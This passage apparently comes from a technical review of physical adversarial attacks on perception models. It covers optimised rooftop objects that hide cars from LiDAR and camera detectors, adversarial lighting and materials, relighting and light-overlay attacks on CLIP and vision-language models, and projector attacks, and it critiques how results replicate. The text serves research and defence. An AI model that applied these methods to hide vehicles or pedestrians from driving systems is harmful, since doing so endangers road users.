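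The attack's success rate was 77.3% on PIXOR, a detector that marks cells as occupied or empty, and 80.9% on a version of PIXOR that records point density. It was 57.5% on PointPillar, which groups points into vertical columns, and 32.3% on PointRCNN, which proposes a box from each point. Tu and colleagues suggest that a nearby car reflects so many beams that the attack can't suppress all of PointRCNN's proposals. Their maps support this, since the success rate on PointRCNN was close to zero near the sensor and rose with distance.

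Objects made for PointPillar hid cars from PIXOR 54.9% of the time, but objects made for PIXOR hid cars from PointPillar only 8.2% of the time. Even between two copies of PIXOR trained from different random starting points, the transfer rate was 73.5% in one direction and 53.9% in the other.

They also started from objects that people tie to car roofs and let each vertex move at most 3 centimetres. A couch hid the car from PIXOR in 23.3% of cases before the attack and 68.6% after it. For a canoe the rate rose from 26.9% to 59.5%, and for a chair only from 14.1% to 23.3%. The attack could also turn the object freely and shift it by up to 10 centimetres, so the increases weren't due to shape alone. The rates before the attack are arguably more worrying for road safety, because nobody had altered those objects.

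### Missed by camera and LiDAR together

Driving systems usually combine several sensors, on the assumption that at least one will be right. A sticker can fool a camera but doesn't change the LiDAR point cloud. Shape affects both sensors, and Cao and colleagues used it to attack them at the same time. They rendered each deformed object as a camera image and a point cloud from matching positions, then lowered the detection scores of both networks together.

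They tested four pairings of a LiDAR model with a camera model, drawn from two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware.AI. For each type of object, they used 100 KITTI scenes in which the pairing had detected the unaltered object. An attack succeeded only if both models missed the altered object, so no rule for combining their outputs could have recovered it. Both models missed the traffic cone and the bench in all 100 scenes, and the toy car in 91 to 97, depending on the pairing. The toy car was probably harder to hide because cars are so common in the training data.

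Random dents of about the same size worked in only 8% of scenes, so the search produced nearly all of the effect. With the cone, reducing the limit on each vertex's movement from 2 centimetres to 1 lowered the success rate from 100% to 93%, and reducing it to half a centimetre lowered the rate to 76%.

These rates come from an easier task than the one Tu and colleagues set for their roof object. Cao and colleagues appear to have made a separate object for each scene, and in the main test it stood a fixed seven metres away. When they moved the cone to random positions between 5 and 35 metres ahead, it still succeeded about 80% of the time, or about 96% if the search had included random shifts and turns. Objects made for one pairing fooled the others about 75% of the time.

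The physical tests were small. On a real road, an older Apollo LiDAR model detected an ordinary 75-centimetre cube in 84 of 99 frames and an adversarial one in 1 of 108. Cao and colleagues tested both sensors together only on a miniature road, where the models missed the adversarial cone at 18 of 20 positions and the ordinary cone at 1. In a driving simulator, Apollo hit the adversarial cone in all 100 runs and never hit the ordinary one.

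### Do the roof results hold up?

In *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) complained that few studies share their code and that differences in equipment make results hard to compare. They put the attacks in a common form, as a search for the physically possible mesh that minimises the attacker's average loss over many scenes, where the loss falls as the detector gets worse at finding the cars. They also set a standard test, in which the attacker starts with a sphere on a car roof, designs the object on one set of scenes and tests it on another. Researchers must also report the object's size and smoothness.

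Cheng and colleagues measured the relative fall in average precision, a score that rewards a detector for finding objects and penalises false alarms. The table shows this fall on KITTI, with detections judged from above, for a plain sphere, a rerun of Tu and colleagues' method, and the better of two versions of the new method.

| Detector | Plain sphere | Older method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
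| PointPillar | 7.1% | 12.2% | 23.6% |
| PointRCNN | 10.2% | 15.5% | 26.7% |
| PV-RCNN | 6.5% | 2.3% | 14.0% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 1.2% | 13.1% | 15.0% |
| SECOND | 1.3% | 3.3% | 7.8% |

These figures look far weaker than the original 57.5% and 32.3% for PointPillar and PointRCNN, but they do not show that the replication failed, because the measures, software and trained weights were different. Average precision still counts a car detected with low confidence, whereas a count of missed cars usually depends on a confidence cut-off.

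Some of the apparent effect of adversarial shapes comes from putting any bulky object on a roof, at least for detectors that have rarely seen one. The starting sphere had little effect on PIXOR in Tu and colleagues' test, but in the rerun it impaired PV-RCNN more than the optimised object did. When Cheng and colleagues moved the objects to CARLA, a driving simulator, the sphere alone lowered average precision by 29% to 44% on four detectors. On three of those, none of the optimised shapes lowered it more than the sphere did.

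Cheng and colleagues' rerun also found that objects on roofs make detectors worse and that attacks transfer unevenly. The ranking of detectors is less certain. PointRCNN had seemed much more robust than PointPillar, but in the rerun it lost slightly more precision than PointPillar when the boxes were scored from above, and less when their height was scored too.

A third result for the same method shows how much the set-up matters. Li and colleagues reimplemented Tu and colleagues' attack in CARLA and reported a 79.3% success rate on PointRCNN, compared with 32.3% in the original study. They tried to hide pedestrians instead of cars, and counted a success when the detector drew no box or one with an overlap below 0.1.

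Their own attack chooses everyday objects for a person to carry. In field tests with a 128-beam LiDAR, six detectors missed the person between 82% and 91% of the time. Here too, simple obstruction explains much of the effect. In simulation, covering a person's torso with simple blocks made detectors fail 80.4% of the time on average. They failed 71.0% of the time when the object description and pose were chosen at random, and 87.7% when the attack optimised them.

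In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) also point out that some studies inflate their success rates by counting objects the detector had already missed before the attack. After excluding those objects, they still found recent detectors as vulnerable as older ones, though they altered the LiDAR points directly and didn't use physical objects. *ATLAS* (2026), a large new benchmark, also alters the data directly, simulating an attacker who adds or removes LiDAR points.

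### Moving a cage instead of the vertices

Cheng and colleagues also point out that limits on size and roughness don't really capture whether an object is plausible. Tang, Du and colleagues (2025) offer one alternative in *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack*. They surround the object with a coarse mesh, the cage, and let the attacker move only the cage's corners. Each point of the object is a weighted average of those corners:

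p_i = Σ_j λ_ij c_j

The weights λ_ij are never negative and add up to 1 for each point. If corner j moves by Δc_j, point i moves by λ_ij Δc_j, so a corner with a weight of 0.3 that moves 2 centimetres moves the point 6 millimetres. Neighbouring points have similar weights and move together, so the surface bulges or bends smoothly, whereas moving each point freely might crumple it. To get a corner's gradient, the attacker multiplies each point's gradient by its weight for that corner and adds up the results.

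On three collections of single objects, this attack always fooled the classifier it was made for. On one collection, shapes made for PointNet, a standard point-cloud classifier, also fooled five other classifiers 21% to 69% of the time. Ten people compared 100 examples from five attacks and picked the caged version as the most plausible 64% of the time. The strongest defence tested, which reconstructs a clean surface from the points, cut the success rate on PointNet from 100% to 25%, so "undefendable" is an exaggeration.

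Tang and colleagues attacked classifiers of isolated objects, which is a very different task from detecting a car in traffic. Their method moves existing points in any direction, while a real LiDAR would measure new points where its beams hit the changed surface. Some of their objects still fooled the classifier after the team printed and rescanned them. A cage could also move the vertices of a roof object, and the beam-tracing program would then generate realistic points.

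### Does shape do more when the sensor measures depth?

*SABER* gives the clearest figures for camera-only detectors. It attacks BEVFormer and two similar detectors, which have to estimate depth from camera images. The attack places objects beside cars, starting from a grey cylinder two metres tall, and optimises both shape and texture. A further experiment on one detector, BEVDet, measures the effects of shape and colour separately. Average precision was 0.263 with plain cylinders in the scene. Optimising only the shape lowered it by 4%, to 0.252, even though each vertex could move up to 10 centimetres. Optimising only the colours lowered it by 48%, to 0.136, and optimising both lowered it to 0.130. The physical test used texture alone.

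Cui and colleagues' deformed cone, which had to work across many street scenes, also did about half as well against cameras as a recoloured one. With LiDAR, a single rooftop shape from Tu and colleagues hid most cars from three of four detectors. This fits the physics, because cameras rely on a dent's shading, which changes with the sun, while LiDAR measures its distance, which doesn't. The camera and LiDAR results aren't directly comparable, though. The roof object's vertices had far more room to move than the cylinder's, the object sat on the target instead of beside it, and Cheng and colleagues' results with spheres suggest that the object's bulk explains part of its effect.

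Cao and colleagues also fooled camera models by changing an object's shape but not its colour. The models missed cones with 2-centimetre dents when the search could fit the dents to one scene. So depth measurement probably helps most when one shape has to work in every scene. Testing this would require showing the same deformed objects to a camera model and a LiDAR model and scoring each model separately. Cao and colleagues ran both kinds of model, but their main success rates count only cases where both failed.

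## Can lighting or material settings in a rendered scene fool a classifier?

Changing only the light in a rendered scene can make an image classifier misclassify it, and the error often persists when the camera moves. Most of the evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who attacked lighting as well as shape. There is much less evidence about material. Recent renderers model gloss and metal in detail, but researchers mainly use them to design painted patterns that fool models in more conditions.

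### A T-shirt and a street sign

Liu and colleagues started with lighting recorded in a real place and described it with 49 spherical harmonic coefficients per colour channel. They then adjusted the coefficients to fool ResNet-101, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They chose camera positions and backgrounds for which the network classified the image correctly before they changed the lighting, and they avoided labels with near-synonyms.

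Under the original light, the network classified a T-shirt correctly with 86% confidence. Under the altered light, it assigned 28% to "miniskirt" and 21% to "T-shirt". It also misclassified a relit street sign as a water tower, with 48% confidence against 18% for "street sign".

The correct label stayed in second place both times. By contrast, the network was confident that the same team's reshaped banana was a slug. A few pictures prove little, but the difference makes sense, because changing the light can hide features that the network relies on, while moving thousands of vertices can also create misleading new ones.

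Liu and colleagues tested whether the search mattered by comparing 10,000 adversarial lights with random ones under the same limit on each coefficient. The adversarial lights fooled the classifier more often.

An attacker has less advantage over random changes when altering lighting than when altering pixels. Suppose only 27 lighting coefficients matter (nine per colour), all with equal influence. An attacker who moves each one in the harmful direction gets an effect of 27 units. Random changes of the same size partly cancel out, typically leaving √27, or about 5 units, so the attacker's advantage is about fivefold. For the 150,000 values in a small image, the same calculation gives an advantage of nearly 400. Lighting is therefore much more likely than pixel noise to cause errors by accident.

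### Other networks and other views

Lights computed to fool ResNet also fooled AlexNet 81.2% of the time, SqueezeNet 78.6%, VGG 65.0% and DenseNet 43.5%. These rates are 3 to 11 percentage points higher than those for altered shapes. As with the shapes, Liu and colleagues don't report how often these networks misclassified the unaltered scenes. Odd lighting may also make an object harder for any network to recognise, so some of these errors may not depend on the details of the attack.

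The difference between light and shape is much larger when the camera moves. Liu and colleagues ran the same 500-view test on both. A light computed for one view fooled the network on 29.4% of the views, and one computed for five views fooled it on 64.2%. For altered shapes, the rates were 0.6% and 3.6%.

If the 500 views include the five from the search, leaving those out would lower the rate for lighting only from 64.2% to 63.8%, assuming the attack worked on all five. All these percentages are multiples of 0.2%, so they may come from 500 views of a single object. Other objects might give quite different rates.

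### Why does a light carry over so much better than a shape?

Adversarial lighting carries over to new viewpoints partly because a matt surface looks equally bright from every direction. But that is also true of a matt object whose shape has been altered, so it can't explain why lighting changes carry over so much better than shape changes.

One likely explanation is that a light affects every side of the object, including sides that were hidden during the search. A shape attack doesn't move hidden vertices, because they have no effect on the image and so their derivatives are zero. If the camera moves a quarter of the way around a ball, half of the faces in view are new. A shape attack made for the first view will have left those faces unchanged, but a lighting attack will have changed the light on them too.

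Dents also create a fine pattern of shading that suits one particular arrangement of pixels, and even a small camera movement shifts and squeezes it. Changing the light on a matt object produces only broad gradients, which look much the same after the camera moves ten degrees around the object.

The number of parameters probably matters as well. A search over 30,000 vertex coordinates can exploit accidental details of a single image, while a search over about 27 useful lighting coefficients is limited to cruder changes, such as darkening the part that makes the object recognisable. These cruder changes are more likely to work from several viewpoints.

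The advantage would probably be smaller for a glossy object, because its highlights move with the camera. It is also unclear how much of the 64.2% is due to unusual lighting in general. Liu and colleagues do not report testing random lights of the same size on the same 500 views, which would help to answer that.

### Is the lighting realistic?

Xiao and colleagues criticised the lighting changes as visible and argued that manipulating light is less realistic in open environments than altering shape or texture. For example, an attacker could repaint an outdoor sign but not control the sunlight on it.

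Liu and colleagues argue that spherical harmonics keep the light natural. In everyday surroundings, light mostly varies gradually from one direction to the next, and a limited number of harmonics can represent only gradual variation. The attacker therefore can't cast a fine pattern onto the object the way a projector could.

This argument shows that the light is smooth, but smooth light can still be implausible. For example, a strong green glow from below is as smooth as the light from an overcast sky. The search may also produce light that can't exist. Because real light is never negative, the coefficient for light from one side can't be more than √3 (about 1.7) times the coefficient for uniform light. A single distant lamp reaches that limit, and the attack's update rule doesn't prevent the search from exceeding it.

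### Attacks with only the sun and sky

Liu and colleagues' skylight attack partly answers the objection about open environments, because it searches only among daylight conditions. Three numbers determine all the lighting coefficients: the sun's angle from overhead θ, its compass direction φ, and the haze τ. Each coefficient is

U_lm(θ, φ, τ) = Ũ_lm(θ, τ) cos(mφ) + Ũ_l,−m(θ, τ) sin(mφ)

Ũ is the coefficient when φ is zero, given by a polynomial in θ and τ that other researchers had fitted to a standard daylight model. The cosine and sine rotate the sky around the vertical axis. When m is 0, the cosine is 1 and the sine is 0, so the patterns with m = 0, which look the same in every compass direction, don't change as the sun moves around.

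To find out which way to move the sun, the attacker adds one more link to the chain rule:

∂U_lm/∂φ = m [Ũ_l,−m cos(mφ) − Ũ_lm sin(mφ)]

The square-root rule for random directions gives a rough idea of why harmful skies were harder to find than other harmful lights. With three useful numbers instead of 27, the image would have to change about three times as much for the same effect. Liu and colleagues report no success rate, so it isn't clear how rare such skies are.

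Even so, the skylight attack is probably their most realistic lighting test. If a network misclassifies a sign when the sun is low in the west and the air is hazy, an attacker only has to wait for such an evening, and the same error could also happen without an attacker.

### Lights like those in the training images

ResNet-101 had learned from photographs, so it might have failed because the rendered lighting was unfamiliar. Madan and colleagues largely ruled out that explanation in their own experiment by training networks on about half a million rendered images and then searching for errors only within the range of lights used in training.

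Each scene had one to four lights of random position, direction, size and colour. The objects came from ShapeNet, with the same plain material replacing all their original textures. The renderer also produced shadows, which Liu and colleagues' renderer leaves out. The table shows how often a small change in lighting made a correct classification wrong, and the average size of that change as a share of the permitted range. The last three networks are transformers, a newer design than the others.

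| Network | Accuracy on new objects | Correct answers overturned | Average change of light |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 70% | 42% | 6.5% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 70% | 36% | 5.4% |
| Anti-aliased network | 74% | 40% | 7.0% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 72% | 25% | 6.7% |
| ViT | 59% | 65% | 4.6% |
| DeiT | 64% | 51% | 4.5% |
| DeiT, distilled | 65% | 55% | 4.5% |

So lighting can cause errors even when the network has trained on similar lights and the renderer includes shadows. But these networks already misclassified 26% to 41% of ordinary images of new objects, and many of their correct answers were probably only narrowly right. ViT was the least accurate and the easiest to fool. The results don't show that a small change in lighting would overturn 40% of a highly accurate network's correct answers.

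Madan and colleagues also looked for lighting and camera settings that were especially likely to cause errors, but found no clear pattern. Avoiding a few bad lighting conditions therefore wouldn't fix these networks.

### Colour, roughness and metal

For a glossy surface, the amount of light that reaches the camera depends on the whole BRDF:

light towards the camera = sum over incoming directions of (BRDF × incoming light × cos θ)

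For a matt surface, the BRDF depends only on the albedo, but other materials need more parameters. *MaterialMVP* (2025), a system that generates materials for 3D models, uses a common scheme from Disney that describes a material by its albedo, roughness and metallic values.

Roughness determines how far a highlight spreads. A glazed mug has low roughness and shows a small, sharp reflection of a window, while a rougher glaze spreads the same reflection into a faint, broad patch. The metallic value separates metals from materials such as clay and plastic. Clay scatters most of the light it reflects. When glazed, it reflects only about 4% of head-on light as a mirror would. A metal scatters almost no light and reflects its surroundings, tinted by its own colour.

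An attack on albedo is a texture attack, which someone could carry out with paint. An attack on roughness or the metallic value changes the surface's finish and can leave its colour unchanged. Liu and colleagues suggested "adversarial materials" as future work. Zeng and colleagues had already attacked a material's BRDF, but most of their attempts failed.

### Why do a few material numbers give so little control?

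Each of the material numbers that Zeng and colleagues adjusted affected many pixels at once, and an attacker usually can't control a real object's material much more finely. *PBR3DGen* (2025), another system that generates materials, builds on the observation that roughness and metallic values tend to be consistent within each part of an object. A mug with a body and a handle might therefore have four such numbers, two for each part. By the square-root rule, an attacker with four numbers would have to change a small image about 200 times as much as a pixel attacker. This estimate is rough because the rule underestimated Zeng and colleagues' material attacks.

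The effect of roughness also depends on the lighting. Changing the roughness of a glazed mug near a window mainly alters the pixels in and around the highlight. In a room that is equally bright in every direction, the same change alters almost nothing, because blurring a uniform reflection leaves it uniform.

The metallic value can have a much larger effect. Changing the mug from clay to chrome replaces its smooth shading with a distorted reflection of the room. This could easily confuse a classifier, but the room and the mug's curves determine the pattern, so the attacker has little control over it. Zeng and colleagues' cap on pixel changes ruled out material changes this large, so it's unclear how often they would succeed.

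An attacker could get finer control by varying the roughness from point to point. Renderers already allow this, since *MaterialMVP* stores roughness and metallic values as maps over the surface. In practice, someone might apply clear matt varnish to a glossy sign in a chosen pattern. The pattern might be hard to see until a lamp or the sun reflected off the sign there, so the attack would work only from some angles.

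### Better materials, but still painted attacks

In their survey, Hull and colleagues count reflectance as part of texture, so the survey has no separate category for attacks on material. They also call lighting attacks underexplored and attribute this to a lack of tools for realistically controlling light across a whole scene.

Better tools now exist, but people still mostly use them to attack colour. In *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) designed patterns to hide cars from detectors. They used a realistic renderer for the surroundings and the unpainted parts of the car, and a simpler differentiable one for the painted parts. Only the painted parts supplied gradients, so the attack could not adjust the realistic materials. Reflections made it harder to tell painted areas from unpainted ones, so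 they rendered the car again without lamps or direct sunlight.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, used a differentiable renderer that includes a BRDF, direct light and light reflected from the surroundings. They took a car's pose and the lighting from a driving simulator and updated only the car's texture.

*R-PGA* comes closest to an attack on material. It represents a car as a cloud of soft blobs and fits their properties to photographs. It models material in detail but alters only the albedo, which gives a fixed colour pattern that doesn't depend on the light in those photographs.

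The attacker here searches for a pattern that works under many lights, rather than for a harmful light as in the attacks on the T-shirt and the street sign. *R-PGA* scores the difficulty of each combination of camera position and surrounding light, and trains the pattern more often on the hardest ones. The pattern lowered average precision, averaged over six detectors, from 0.61 to 0.07. An earlier version without adjustable lighting lowered it to 0.16, although the newer version also picks camera positions differently.

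Few published attacks manipulate roughness, gloss or retroreflection (the property that makes road signs shine back at headlights). *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) describes an attack that uses an unusual surface property, fluorescence. The attacker applies fluorescent ink to a traffic sign and later shines invisible ultraviolet light on it to make the ink glow. Different versions aim to hide a sign, create a false one or change how a network reads it. The paper reports success rates of at least 96.72% against five common defences.

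An ordinary BRDF doesn't model fluorescence, because the ink absorbs light of one colour and emits another. But once the ink glows, the camera records coloured patches on a flat sign, so the attack is closer to adding paint that someone can switch on than to changing the sign's gloss.

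## Do lighting attacks work on photographs and under real lamps?

Lighting attacks work on photographs and under real lamps, but changed lighting accounts for only part of the reported effect. Attacking a photograph requires a program that relights it, and the program may change more than the light. With real light, most of the high success rates come from beams and projected patterns, which act more like temporary paint than a change of lighting.

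### Relighting without a 3D model

A photograph of a mug comes without a mesh, normals or albedo. One solution is to estimate the normals and the original light from the photograph, then rescale each pixel. A matt surface's brightness is its albedo times its shading (the light it receives), so

new brightness = old brightness × new shading / old shading

Suppose a point on a mug has a brightness of 0.40 when the lamp is at 60 degrees to the surface normal. Moving the lamp to 30 degrees raises the shading, which is the cosine of that angle, from 0.50 to 0.87. The brightness rises in the same proportion, to 0.69, so the attacker can calculate it without knowing the albedo.

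In *Adversarial Relighting Against Face Recognition*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021) used this formula to attack networks that judge whether two photographs show the same person. They described the light with nine spherical harmonic coefficients and took ten gradient steps. They measured the chance that two photographs of the same person score as more alike than two of different people. For the network FaceNet and a set of celebrity photographs, that chance was 0.997 before the attack. When each coefficient could change by up to 0.8, random relighting lowered it to 0.951 and adversarial relighting to 0.725. With a limit of 0.1, adversarial relighting lowered it only to 0.995.

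Recent attacks on vision-language models instead use IC-Light, a diffusion model, which is a network that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. The attacker gives it the photograph and a second picture that represents the lighting. Its training relies on light from several lamps adding up. IC-Light has learned to preserve the albedo but can still change it, unlike the shading formula, which keeps it fixed by construction.

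### Searching over three lights

In *When Lighting Deceives*, Liu and colleagues (a different team from the one that relit the T-shirt) call their method the Illumination Transformation Attack. They build the lighting picture from soft round spots. Each spot has a position, an intensity I and a radius r, and at a distance d from its centre its brightness is

I × exp(−d² / 2r²)

The spot has 61% of its full brightness at a distance of r from its center and 14% at 2r. With three spots, the attacker controls twelve numbers. The positions have no depth, so an attacker can't work out from the result where to put lamps in a real room.

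Liu and colleagues consider IC-Light non-differentiable, so they use the same kind of evolutionary search as Madan and colleagues. The search tries 20 sets of lights per round for up to 200 rounds, or up to 4,000 relit versions of one photograph. It lowers the probability of the correct label, with penalties for images that differ too much from the original and for lights placed too close together.

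The targets were four versions of CLIP, which classifies a photograph by finding the category name that matches it best. The test used 300 photographs from COCO and 80 category names. The table shows the share of photographs that each version classified correctly.

| Network | Original | Random relighting | Optimised relighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 71% | 46% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 81% | 64% |
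| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 93% | 84% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 67% | 51% |

Random relighting alone caused between a third and three-fifths of each drop. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models resist better, and the largest, EVA-CLIP, did resist best. But Meta-CLIP lost 34 points and OpenAI CLIP lost 42, even though their image encoders are the same size, so size isn't the only factor.

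Two lights worked better than three. The third light may get in the way, because the intensity can't go below 0.5 and so the light is always on. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the search was poor.

They then gave the relit pictures to six models that write captions and answer questions, including versions of LLaVA and BLIP-2. The search had used only CLIP image encoders, so these were transfer attacks. The share of answers that GPT-4 marked correct fell by 20 to 26 percentage points with optimised relighting, compared with 3 to 15 with random relighting. LLaVA-1.6 went from 64% on the originals to 50% with random relighting and 43% with optimised relighting. Caption scores fell less, by about 10 to 16 points.

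### Lighting proposed by GPT

Yang and colleagues also use IC-Light, but they first show the photograph to GPT-4o and ask it for two colours and a direction. A simple program draws a lighting picture that fades from one colour to the other in that direction, and IC-Light relights the photograph to match. The attack first adjusts the two colours and the balance between them, then adjusts the lighting picture pixel by pixel. Both stages use gradients computed through IC-Light, an approach Liu and colleagues had thought impractical.

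The tests used 1,000 photographs from each of several collections. On COCO, BLIP's accuracy at answering questions fell from 86.5% to 58.3%, and BLIP-2's from 56.8% to 40.3%. The caption tests used several scores, including CIDEr, which compares a caption's phrases with those in captions written by people. BLIP-2's CIDEr score on COCO fell from 1.330 to 0.811.

Most of that fall came from the second stage. Adjusting only the colours and their balance lowered the score to 1.136, while adjusting only the lighting picture lowered it to 0.868. The second stage can change each pixel of the lighting picture separately, so the picture no longer has to resemble light from any lamp. This makes the stage closer to a pixel attack passed through IC-Light than to a search for harmful lighting.

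GPT-4o's advice made almost no difference to the attack's strength. The final score was 0.811 with the advice and 0.829 with random starting colours. The prompt also specified lighting that would "effectively obscure the details in the image" and suggested dark colours such as black, so people might make some of the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues show examples in which the content remains clear, but they don't describe asking people the same questions about the relit pictures.

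These experiments also provide little evidence about the leading models of 2026. The models that Liu and colleagues tested on captioning and question answering had at most seven billion parameters. Both teams used GPT models as assistants or judges, but neither attacked them.

### Does the relighting program change the object too?

Both teams say that relighting leaves a picture's content unchanged, but other researchers have found that IC-Light sometimes changes it. In the comparisons in *PI-Light* (2026), IC-Light and ChatGPT-4o both had trouble preserving albedo. For example, a monkey came out looking older and a bicycle changed colour. *Neural Gaffer* (2024) shows IC-Light's highlights moving inconsistently as the light rotates, and *DifFRelight* (2024) reports that IC-Light can't produce precise lighting from a given direction. All three works promote rival relighting methods and may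 have picked unflattering examples, although readers can easily check the bicycle's colour change by eye.

If the albedo changes, the attack has altered the texture as well as the light. The original answer to a question about colour might then no longer be right, as with the objects that Zeng and colleagues' attack recoloured.

Random relighting is a control that shows how much the search adds, but it can't separate the effect of unusual light from that of IC-Light's redrawing, because every relit picture has both. A better test would be to reproduce the original lighting with IC-Light and measure accuracy, but neither team reports doing this. GPT-4o's ratings suggest that IC-Light has a visible effect even without a search. On a four-point scale of naturalness, the original photographs averaged 3.65, while random relighting scored 2.56 and optimised relighting 2.11 for OpenCLIP.

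### A lamp or a temporary texture?

With real light, the albedo can't change, but attackers differ in how finely they control the light. At a point on a matt mug,

brightness = albedo × (room light + added light)

With a distant lamp, the mug's shape determines how the added light varies from point to point. A projector can add a different amount at every point. Someone could produce the same picture in the room light alone by repainting each point, multiplying its albedo by

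1 + added light / room light

If the room light is 0.5 and the projector adds 0.25, paint would have to be 1.5 times as reflective as the original surface to look the same without the projector. In daylight 50 times as strong as the room light, the same projection would match paint only 1.01 times as reflective, so the pattern would almost disappear. A projected pattern therefore works like a texture that the attacker can switch on and off, but it fades in bright surroundings.

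Zhang and colleagues truly changed the lighting in their face experiment. They photographed a volunteer, computed a harmful light, and had a robot arm move a bulb until the light on the scene matched it as closely as possible. On the computer, the harmful light reduced the similarity between the volunteer's picture and a reference picture from 0.71 to 0.31. Under the real bulb, the similarity fell only to 0.59, a drop 30% as large as the digital one. A single bulb may not be able to reproduce a light described by nine coefficients. The test involved one person, and Zhang and colleagues don't say whether a system would reject a match at 0.59.

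Lamps can have a much larger effect on robots. In simulations reported in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026), an optimised spotlight made a robot arm fail every task, although random spotlights had already caused most of the failures.

### A torch and a paper cut-out

Earlier attacks used laser beams, shadows and neon lamps. *Adversarial Neon Beam* (Hu, Shi and Li, 2022) reports an 81.82% success rate for neon light in physical tests against ResNet-50.

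Zhao, Hu and colleagues used a coloured triangle of light in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*. Nine numbers describe the triangle. Three give the centre and radius of a circle, three place the corners on that circle, and three set the colour. The radius is at most a fifth of the picture's shorter side, so the triangle covers at most about 5% of a square picture. A genetic algorithm searches for an effective triangle, using 50 candidates for up to 200 generations.

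On the 300 photographs Liu and colleagues used, the triangle cut accuracy to 29% for OpenCLIP, 23% for Meta-CLIP, 36% for EVA-CLIP and 11% for OpenAI CLIP. It also transferred better to models that answer questions. LLaVA-1.6 fell from 64% correct to 26%, and one version of BLIP-2 from 63% to 6%.

These are digital results, and the triangle behaves more like a translucent sticker than like light. It lays a colour over the photograph at 50% opacity. On a red surface with red, green and blue values of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, a pure blue overlay would give 0.4, 0.05 and 0.55, which is purple. A real blue lamp that doubled the blue light would raise the blue value only to 0.2, because the surface absorbs most of the blue light. This difference may be why the overlay does more damage than relighting the whole scene.

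For the physical test, Zhao and colleagues put a coloured plastic sheet and a paper cut-out in front of a torch. They started the search from the plastic's colour as the camera recorded it. They then filmed each object for five to seven seconds with a phone on a tripod and counted the share of frames that each network misclassified. They report these rates for individual examples, not averages over a larger set of objects. Frames from a fixed camera are nearly identical, so a high rate shows only that an attack works consistently on that object.

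The physical attack succeeded more often against EVA-CLIP and OpenCLIP than against OpenAI CLIP, although OpenAI CLIP had been the easiest network to fool in the digital test and EVA-CLIP the hardest. The simulation therefore seems to predict poorly which networks are vulnerable to a real torch, but there were too few examples to be sure. *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025) describes a similar problem with an earlier projector attack, which worked less well in reality because reflectance, room light and camera noise are hard to simulate.

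The captions and answers from the triangle's physical tests are also individual examples. Under the torch, one model described a bowl on a shelf as a coffee table with a built-in sink, and others mistook a backpack for a vase or a computer mouse for a remote control. A randomly chosen triangle would have been a useful comparison. *Projecting Trouble* (Nichols and Jasper, 2018) included that kind of control, comparing room light, plain white projector light, a randomly placed square and an optimised square.

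### One projection for many viewpoints

A projector gives the attacker much finer control than a torch. In *VIPA*, Han, Deng and Huang (2026) designed a single pattern to fool three image classifiers from many directions. They photographed the scene from 18 viewpoints while projecting several known patterns onto it. They then used the photographs to build a differentiable model of the scene, including its shape, albedo and roughness, and of how the projector's light reaches the camera.

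The search starts from plain grey light, which leaves room to darken points as well as brighten them. At each of 30 steps, it renders all 18 views and adds up the gradients for the three classifiers. If any view doesn't yet fool a classifier with enough confidence, or the colour change is still small, the search strengthens the attack. Otherwise it makes the pattern less visible.

The finished patterns were projected onto five real scenes, and each scene was photographed from 20 new viewpoints. The classifiers gave a wrong label 74.89% of the time, and in a separate targeted test they gave the chosen wrong label 32.00% of the time. An earlier method that used one view reached 56.89% and 18.78%.

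In a further test on three other scenes, they varied the number of views in the search.

| Views used in the search | Any wrong label | Chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.74% | 10.18% |
| 5 | 68.52% | 20.74% |
| 9 | 79.26% | 29.44% |
| 12 | 82.78% | 38.89% |
| 18 | 90.93% | 51.48% |

More views help, as they did with altered meshes. But 18 views gave 90.93% on these three scenes and 74.89% on the original five, so the choice of scene makes a large difference.

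The untargeted rates may also include some ordinary mistakes. Han and colleagues define the correct label as the one a classifier gives most often across the views under grey light. Their formula counts any other label as a success, even at viewpoints where the classifier already gave a different label under grey light. The targeted rates are better evidence, because a classifier is unlikely to give the attacker's label by accident.

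The attack takes a lot of preparation. Fitting the model takes about 15 minutes per scene, and computing the pattern takes another 30 to 45. Dark objects reflect too little of the projected light for an accurate model, and dense leaves hide too much of a plant. The object must also stay still from the first photograph to the final projection. Even a slight movement can misalign the pattern, and the team often had to start again.

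## How often does turning an object or moving the camera cause an error?

Classifiers trained on ordinary photographs mislabel most objects shown in a completely random pose. They get about half of random views wrong when the camera stays at a moderate distance, and a deliberate search finds a viewpoint that causes an error for nearly every object. These errors occur without any change to the object's shape, paint or lighting.

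### Thirty objects in random poses

Alcorn and colleagues chose their 30 textured models, mostly vehicles and street objects, from about 100 they had bought. To check that the models were realistic, they rendered each one from 36 ordinary views. Inception-v3 named 83% of these correctly, compared with 77% of ImageNet photographs. They also compared renders of a separate set of 17 models with photographs of the same real objects in the same poses, and the network's top answer agreed for 71% of the 56 pairs. Although the models weren't perfect copies, poor rendering can't explain the network's near-total failure.

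They then placed each of the 30 objects against a plain background and drew all six pose numbers at random, three million times per object. Inception-v3 classified the median object correctly in only 3.09% of poses. Accuracy was lowest for the jeep, at 0.29%, and highest for the umbrella, at 49.88%. A few objects with much higher accuracy raised the average to about 7%.

The network's wrong answers covered 990 of its 1,000 labels. The median object received 240 different wrong labels, even counting only errors made with at least 70% confidence. The network's confidence was typically lower when it was wrong (0.21) than when it was right (0.41).

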